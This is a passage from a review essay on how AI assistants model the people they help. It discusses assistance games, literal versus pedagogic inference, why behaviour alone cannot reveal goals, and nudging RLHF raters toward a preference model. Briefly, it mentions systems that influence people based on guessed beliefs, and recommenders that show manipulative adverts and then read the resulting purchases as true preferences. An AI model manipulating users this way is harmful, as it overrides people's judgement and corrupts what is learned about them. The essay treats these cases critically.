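Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, show that this approach can work on a much larger problem. They study assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a goal but only the person knows it at the start. In their version, the two build a house together in Minecraft. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies considered fewer than 20 goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict both the goal and the person's next actions, then searches through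 possible futures to choose its action.

The researchers needed a model of the person before training the assistant, so they compared eight, four of which appear in the table. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts what real people do when building alone, so lower is better. The last two columns show how much of the house the model, or a person, had built.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy | Built after 3 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
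|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, trained with the algorithm PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Maximises reward, trained with the algorithm AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitates recorded players and plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | n/a | 25% | 95% |

The two models that only pursue the goal predict people very badly, partly because they build far too fast. Pure imitation predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. Combining imitation with planning is nearly as accurate as pure imitation and builds at a realistic speed, and these combined models also tended to produce the best assistants. A higher-level user model that assumed near-perfect planning could fail for the same reason as the first two.

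In simulation, an assistant trained with the combined model built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3%. In a separate study, 16 participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

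The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had placed several blocks wrongly and the person removed one or two, it removed the others. A person might remove a single block because she expects the assistant to infer the rest, which would be level-3 behaviour. But none of the eight models explicitly represents what a person thinks the assistant will infer. They can reproduce such behaviour only as far as it appears in the recordings, which cover 18 building sessions by five people. An experienced player acted as the assistant in half of them, and people may treat a machine differently.

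A different approach leaves the strategic reasoning to the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which the assistant cannot see, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. A joint strategy specifies the person's action for each preference and the assistant's response to each action. With only ten possible preferences and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are about 30 billion joint strategies.

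Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the two can nevertheless learn efficiently to achieve, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best joint strategy. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. In their solution, the person's algorithm works out a strategy for both sides and rarely changes it, so the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant needs no user model and can use any learning algorithm that adjusts well enough to occasional changes.

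This guarantee holds for a person who follows the prescribed algorithm, but the proof gives no evidence that people do. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, which would be difficult in drug design because a molecule's value may not become clear for years. The assistant may have only the chemist's reactions to learn from, in which case it would need a user model.

All of these programs learn about a person within one task. Gena proposes a user model that lasts from one meeting to the next. After each observation, the system revises its hypotheses about the person's mental states:

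new hypotheses = U(current hypotheses, new evidence, the system's own state)

U stands for whichever revision method the designer chooses. A lasting model could spare a system from relearning in every conversation whether someone tends to plan their answers. But the model would have to be easy to revise, because people's levels in one kind of game were poor predictors of their levels in another.

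To predict strategic behaviour, a model of a user's mind must also include what the user believes about the system. In Gena's example of the care robot, the hypotheses are about what the patient believes about the medication, so the robot would still need hypotheses about what he believes about the robot. If he expects it to report missed pills to his doctor, he might say he has taken a pill when he hasn't.

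Gena is still implementing the proposal and has not tested it with users. She warns that such systems may attribute beliefs or emotions to people who never expressed them, and may then influence people based on those guesses. She therefore wants these systems to track their uncertainty, revise their hypotheses cautiously and let users see and contest what has been inferred about them.

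## When the simpler user model is the safer choice

Simulations by Peltola and colleagues showed that an assistant with a higher-level user model can learn more from each action, but can also go further wrong if the person doesn't reason as the model assumes. Similarly, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that whenever a person and a robot share a goal, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that fails to notice when the person is teaching.

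### Acting for a goal and teaching it

Milli and Dragan define two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

- **The literal person (H0)** acts directly for the goal.
- **The literal robot (R0)** infers the goal on the assumption that the person is literal.
- **The pedagogic person (H1)** acts so that a literal robot will learn the goal.
- **The pedagogic robot (R1)** infers the goal on the assumption that the person is pedagogic.

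In one example, a robot watches where a person walks to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. The robot already knows that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

Suppose each robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, and then sees the person on the pavement. The literal robot lowers the probability to 33%, because a literal person might have taken the pavement anyway. The pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot's conclusion is much too strong.

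To see how much this lowers the payoff, suppose each robot then has an errand. Crossing the grass is worth 4 units if it is allowed and −8 if it is forbidden, and taking the pavement is worth 0. The robot can ask first, which lowers its payoff by 1 unit. Both robots cross if they saw the person on the grass. If they saw the person on the pavement, the literal robot asks and the pedagogic robot takes the pavement. The table shows the average payoffs.

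| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.25 | 1 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.5 | 2 |

Write U(H, R) for the payoff that a person H and a robot R achieve together. Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs always have the same ranking, apart from ties:

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic person.
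2. H1 does at least as well with the literal robot as H0 does, because that is the purpose of teaching.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so no other robot does better with a literal person.

The person doesn't have to teach perfectly, as long as trying to teach doesn't make things worse. The proof also works for any two neighbouring levels of reasoning.

However, the ranking guarantees only that the literal robot's worse result is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's worse result (1.25 against 1 in the example). The pedagogic robot still earns more on average if more than a third of people teach.

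A learner can benefit greatly from having a correct model of its teacher. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) tests artificial teachers and learners, and scores them by multiplying the learner's accuracy at inferring goals by its accuracy at reaching them. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a naive teacher and a literal learner scored 0.15. A pedagogic teacher raised the literal learner's score to 0.31, and a learner that expected pedagogic teaching reached 0.62. The naive teacher and literal learner needed 500 demonstrations per goal to do as well. But the teachers and learners were all programs, so the designer knew how each teacher taught.

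### A test with people who were teaching

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, crossing orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. The robot had to infer which one applied from the person's path.

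One group earned two cents for each of their own points. The other group also earned a bonus for points scored by a learner, who would see their path before moving through a different grid. People in this second group more often visited several safe colours and walked over safe tiles repeatedly, which shows that many of them were trying to teach.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal robot when people were teaching, though not significantly. In simulations where artificial people followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. The problem was therefore that real teachers differed from the model, even though cognitive scientists had fitted its settings to human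 demonstrations.

Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how much they teach. The literal model better described 89.7% of people in the first group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those in the second. When they simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

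This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways. One possible reason is that they were teaching another person, while the pedagogic model assumes a literal learner. People may teach differently when they expect the learner to recognise a lesson.

To allow for both kinds of behaviour, Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a mixed user model, in which the person follows the pedagogic model at some steps and the literal model at others. The mixture fit the teachers' paths far better than either model alone, even when one of the two had a weight of only 1%. This is probably because a single step to which a pure model gives almost no probability can ruin its fit to a whole path. But the robot that used the mixture inferred the reward function no more accurately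 than before.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

A model can predict people better and still be worse for inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, recast here as a choice between three routes. Three people have goal A and six have goal B.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
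| First model, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine choices four times as likely as the second model does. But under both models, only people with goal A take the left route and only people with goal B take the right, so the robot is unsure only about people on the middle route. If it starts with equal odds, it keeps them for anyone on that route under the first model, but assigns goal B a probability of 67% under the second. Two of the three people on the middle route had goal B, so the true goals have a joint probability of 0.148 under the second model, against 0.125 under the first.

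The less accurate model performs better here because its error offsets an error in the robot's prior. Goal B was twice as common as goal A, but the prior gave them equal probability. With the correct prior, the first model would be better at both tasks. An exactly correct user model with the correct prior cannot be beaten on average, but developers always have to choose among models that are partly wrong.

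These findings are consistent with much of what Çelikok and colleagues claim. In their scheme, the literal person is at level 1. The pedagogic person is close to level 3 because she expects the robot to interpret her path as aimed at a goal. The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' paths better than the literal model, which fits the claim by Çelikok and colleagues that lower-level models fit strategic people worse. The experiment contradicts only the further conclusion that an assistant should use whichever model fits better.

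The theorem also covers only people who share the robot's goal, so it doesn't apply to a rater who exaggerates to pull a language model towards her own taste at other raters' expense. Even when the goal is shared, whether someone counts as pedagogic depends on what the payoff measures. The viewer who withholds a "like" may get a better feed from a passive recommender than an honest viewer would, which fits the ranking. But if the payoff were the recommender's accuracy about her taste, withholding the "like" would lower it, and she would no longer count as pedagogic.

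### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

Higher-level models have another weakness, which is that they leave more to infer from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limits. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, three very different descriptions fit everything a person does:

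- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person always does what they most want, and wants exactly what they do.
- The person always does what they least want, and wants the opposite of what they do.

More data cannot rule any of these out, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that preferring the simplest one doesn't help. A program for any of the three descriptions needs little more than a record of the person's behaviour. A realistic description also has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are, so it is probably longer. Reversing both the goal and the planner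 in a realistic description gives an opposite description of about the same length.

Their poker example shows how this can happen. Alice holds a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. These goals are opposites, but either could explain the call.

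Observers do make sensible judgements about people like Alice, for instance by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these judgements depend on assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observers cannot learn these assumptions from the behaviour they observe. Çelikok and colleagues accept this point, writing that an assistant cannot infer a user's goal without knowing how the user plans. They add that a user model has to be simple enough to learn.

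The problem gets worse when an action may serve either the person's goal or the purpose of moving the assistant. Let t be how much the viewer enjoys a cat video, and s the effect she expects a "like" to have on her feed. With a precision of 1, the noisy-choice rule gives

P(like) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t + s)))

If the user presses "like" 20% of the time, then t + s is about −1.39, where t is how much she enjoys the videos and s is the effect of the consequences she expects from a "like". She may enjoy the videos (t = 1) but fear the consequences (s = −2.39), or she may dislike the videos (t = −1.39) and expect no consequences (s = 0). A passive model avoids this ambiguity by fixing s at zero, which gives a single answer that may be wrong. A strategic model allows any t and s that add up to −1.39, so its answer depends heavily on what the developer assumed about them beforehand.

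A change in the recommender can separate the two quantities, as the platform's announcement did in the earlier example. This works only if her taste stayed the same and she believed the announcement, and her clicks alone cannot establish either. Unless she provides evidence of both, an assistant with a strategic model should stay unsure about her taste. Uncertainty may still be better than a confident mistake if the assistant can ask her or act cautiously.

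An assistant that influences people makes their goals even harder to identify. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the purchases that people really like the products. But a person might make the same purchase because they wanted the product all along or because the advertisement overrode their judgement.

### How much a small error costs

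Developers might accept an imperfect user model if small errors in it caused only small errors in the inferred goals. Researchers disagree about how often this is true. Hong and Bhatia show that the error in the goals is at most proportional to the error in the model if a condition called strong log-concavity holds. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward for some outcome makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. They give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but find that many natural biases satisfy it.

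They also tested the result with people. Ten participants tried to land a spacecraft in a video game and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then used a series of user models to infer the landing pad's position from the program's behaviour. The closer a model came to the imitated behaviour, the more accurate the inference was. This is encouraging, but the landing pad's position is a single number, far simpler than most human goals.

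Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They criticise Hong and Bhatia for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, and for measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions. Two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders, so Skalse and Abate measure how much the rankings differ. By this measure, no user model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the noisy-choice rule, can guarantee a small error in the inferred goals, however small its error about behaviour.

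People with weak, opposite preferences behave almost identically. Someone who slightly prefers A might choose it 50.1% of the time, and someone who slightly prefers B might choose A 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in the model can therefore reverse the inferred preference. But a mistake about such a weak preference may do the person little harm, so the theorem probably makes the practical danger look greater than it is.

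Two of their other results matter more for strategic users. An error about the precision doesn't harm the inferred ranking, but even a small error about how the person's actions affect the world can do great harm. Suppose a viewer thinks that a "like" is equally likely to improve her feed by 100 units or worsen it by 100, so she is indifferent to pressing the button. An assistant that puts the odds at 51 to 49 in favour of improvement expects her to gain 2 units on average by pressing it. It will infer from her indifference that she dislikes the current video by 2 units, and this error grows with the stakes.

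This is a warning to anyone building a strategic user model, which has to include how people expect the assistant to respond. But it isn't a reason to prefer passive models, because leaving out the assistant's response is also an error about the effects of people's actions, and often a larger one. The kind of error may matter more than its size, and *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* suggests that designers could limit the damage by deliberately erring towards the less harmful kinds.

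Another cautious option is to assume less about the person and accept learning less about them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer trying out different genres. If the observer assumes only that the person's choices become, on average, nearly as good as always choosing the best option, the observer can do almost as well as the person by copying their latest choice. But the paper proves that no method can reliably learn from this assumption how much the person values the other options.

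The observer can learn those values under the stronger assumption that the person follows the noisy-choice rule and that their estimates approach the truth quickly enough. An assistant that only has to repeat what works can therefore rely on the simpler assumption. An assistant that has to choose among unfamiliar options, such as new molecules for a chemist, needs to know more about what the person values, so it has to take the greater risk of relying on the stronger assumption.

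### Matching a partner's level

In a joint task, the best level for an assistant depends on the person's level. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025) studied this with a simulated rescue in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*. A medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms without communicating, and try to save as many people as possible. In some rounds they do best in the same room, because the firefighter can suppress the fire for the medic. In others they should separate, and in the rest one room is better whatever the partner does.

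The researchers built two kinds of artificial partner that learn from experience. A level-1 partner learns how well its own choices turn out and ignores the other player. A level-2 partner predicts what a level-1 player will choose and picks the room that goes best with that choice. In simulations, pairs with one partner at each level did best, especially when they needed to choose different rooms. Two level-1 partners have no way to coordinate. Two level-2 partners can fail because each adjusts to what it expects the other to do, without expecting the other to adjust too. For example, if they need to choose different rooms and each expects the other to go left, both go right.

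This advantage disappeared when people took part. The analysis covered 194 participants, who each played 90 rounds. The researchers hid the partner's choices from them to keep them at level 1, so a level-2 partner should have been ideal. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), teams with a level-2 partner averaged 0.64 and teams with a level-1 partner 0.65. Teams with a partner that chose at random averaged 0.54, and those with an optimal partner 0.86.

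The level-2 partner's predictions were probably too inaccurate to be useful. Even by the end, they matched at most 65% of people's choices, when guessing would have matched about half. Fitting the partner's model of the person to each participant raised this to 80% within the first 15 rounds. When Seow and colleagues replayed the recorded choices with these fitted models, the level-2 partner's results improved in the rounds where the players should separate. But the recorded choices could not change in response to the new partner, as a real person's might, and the researchers fitted the models after the experiment.

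An assistant can therefore fail by reasoning too little, by reasoning as far as its partner does, or by reasoning to the right depth from a poor model of the person. People's levels of reasoning also vary from game to game, so an assistant can't safely choose one level and keep it.

### Changing how people answer

Designers can also keep the simple model and try to make people behave as it assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game where a vehicle collects coins and drives to a destination. Participants chose which of two short paths they preferred, and an algorithm tried to infer the game's scoring rules from their choices.

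The most common user model assumes that people compare the total reward collected along each path. A rival model assumes that they compare regret, meaning how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions. A path that collects a few coins but leads away from the destination may have both higher total reward and higher regret than another path. The researchers tried to move people towards each model by displaying the relevant number for each path, training them to calculate it, or rewording the question. For instance, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage attention to total reward.

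| What the researchers changed | Intended model | Closer fit to that model? | Better inference of the scoring rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | Total reward | Yes | No, worse |
| Trained people in the same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in a different game | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
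| Trained people in a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Total reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | No significant change | Yes |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because it requires the scoring rules that the algorithm is trying to learn. Training and rewording are more practical, but their experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the last column is based on a visual comparison without a statistical test. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one way of judging paths significantly increased the fit of a different one.

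As in the example with three routes, a better fit didn't guarantee a better inference. Training people to compare total rewards made their answers fit the model better but led to worse inferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the scoring rules from such comparisons. They also suspect that calculating regret tired people out, which would explain why training them to do it did not carry over to a new game.

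These methods correct misunderstandings about how to answer, but they don't remove reasons to answer strategically. The participants judged paths by scoring rules the researchers had taught them, and had no stake in what the algorithm learned. A rater who wants a language model to adopt her views could understand the question perfectly and still exaggerate.

Explicit controls could sometimes remove a user's reason to behave strategically. Suppose a video platform lets a viewer set how many cat videos she sees, and her likes no longer affect that number. She can then like a video she enjoys without worrying about her feed. In the formula for her likes, s becomes zero, so the passive model is correct again and the platform doesn't need a theory of her reasoning.

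For this to work, she has to find the control and believe that it does what the platform claims. The platform must also stop using likes to decide how many cat videos to show, or she will soon have reason to hold back likes again. She may also use the control strategically if the platform treats her setting as one piece of evidence among many, for example by asking for no cat videos when she only wants fewer. She has no reason to exaggerate if the platform follows her setting exactly.

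The field experiment that Cen and colleagues call for could also test such a control if the platform gave it to half of its users instead of an explanation. If people had been holding back likes to protect their feeds, those with the control should press "like" more often on the same videos. The platform should also check whether they are happier with what they see, since the control could make people more honest in their likes without improving their recommendations.
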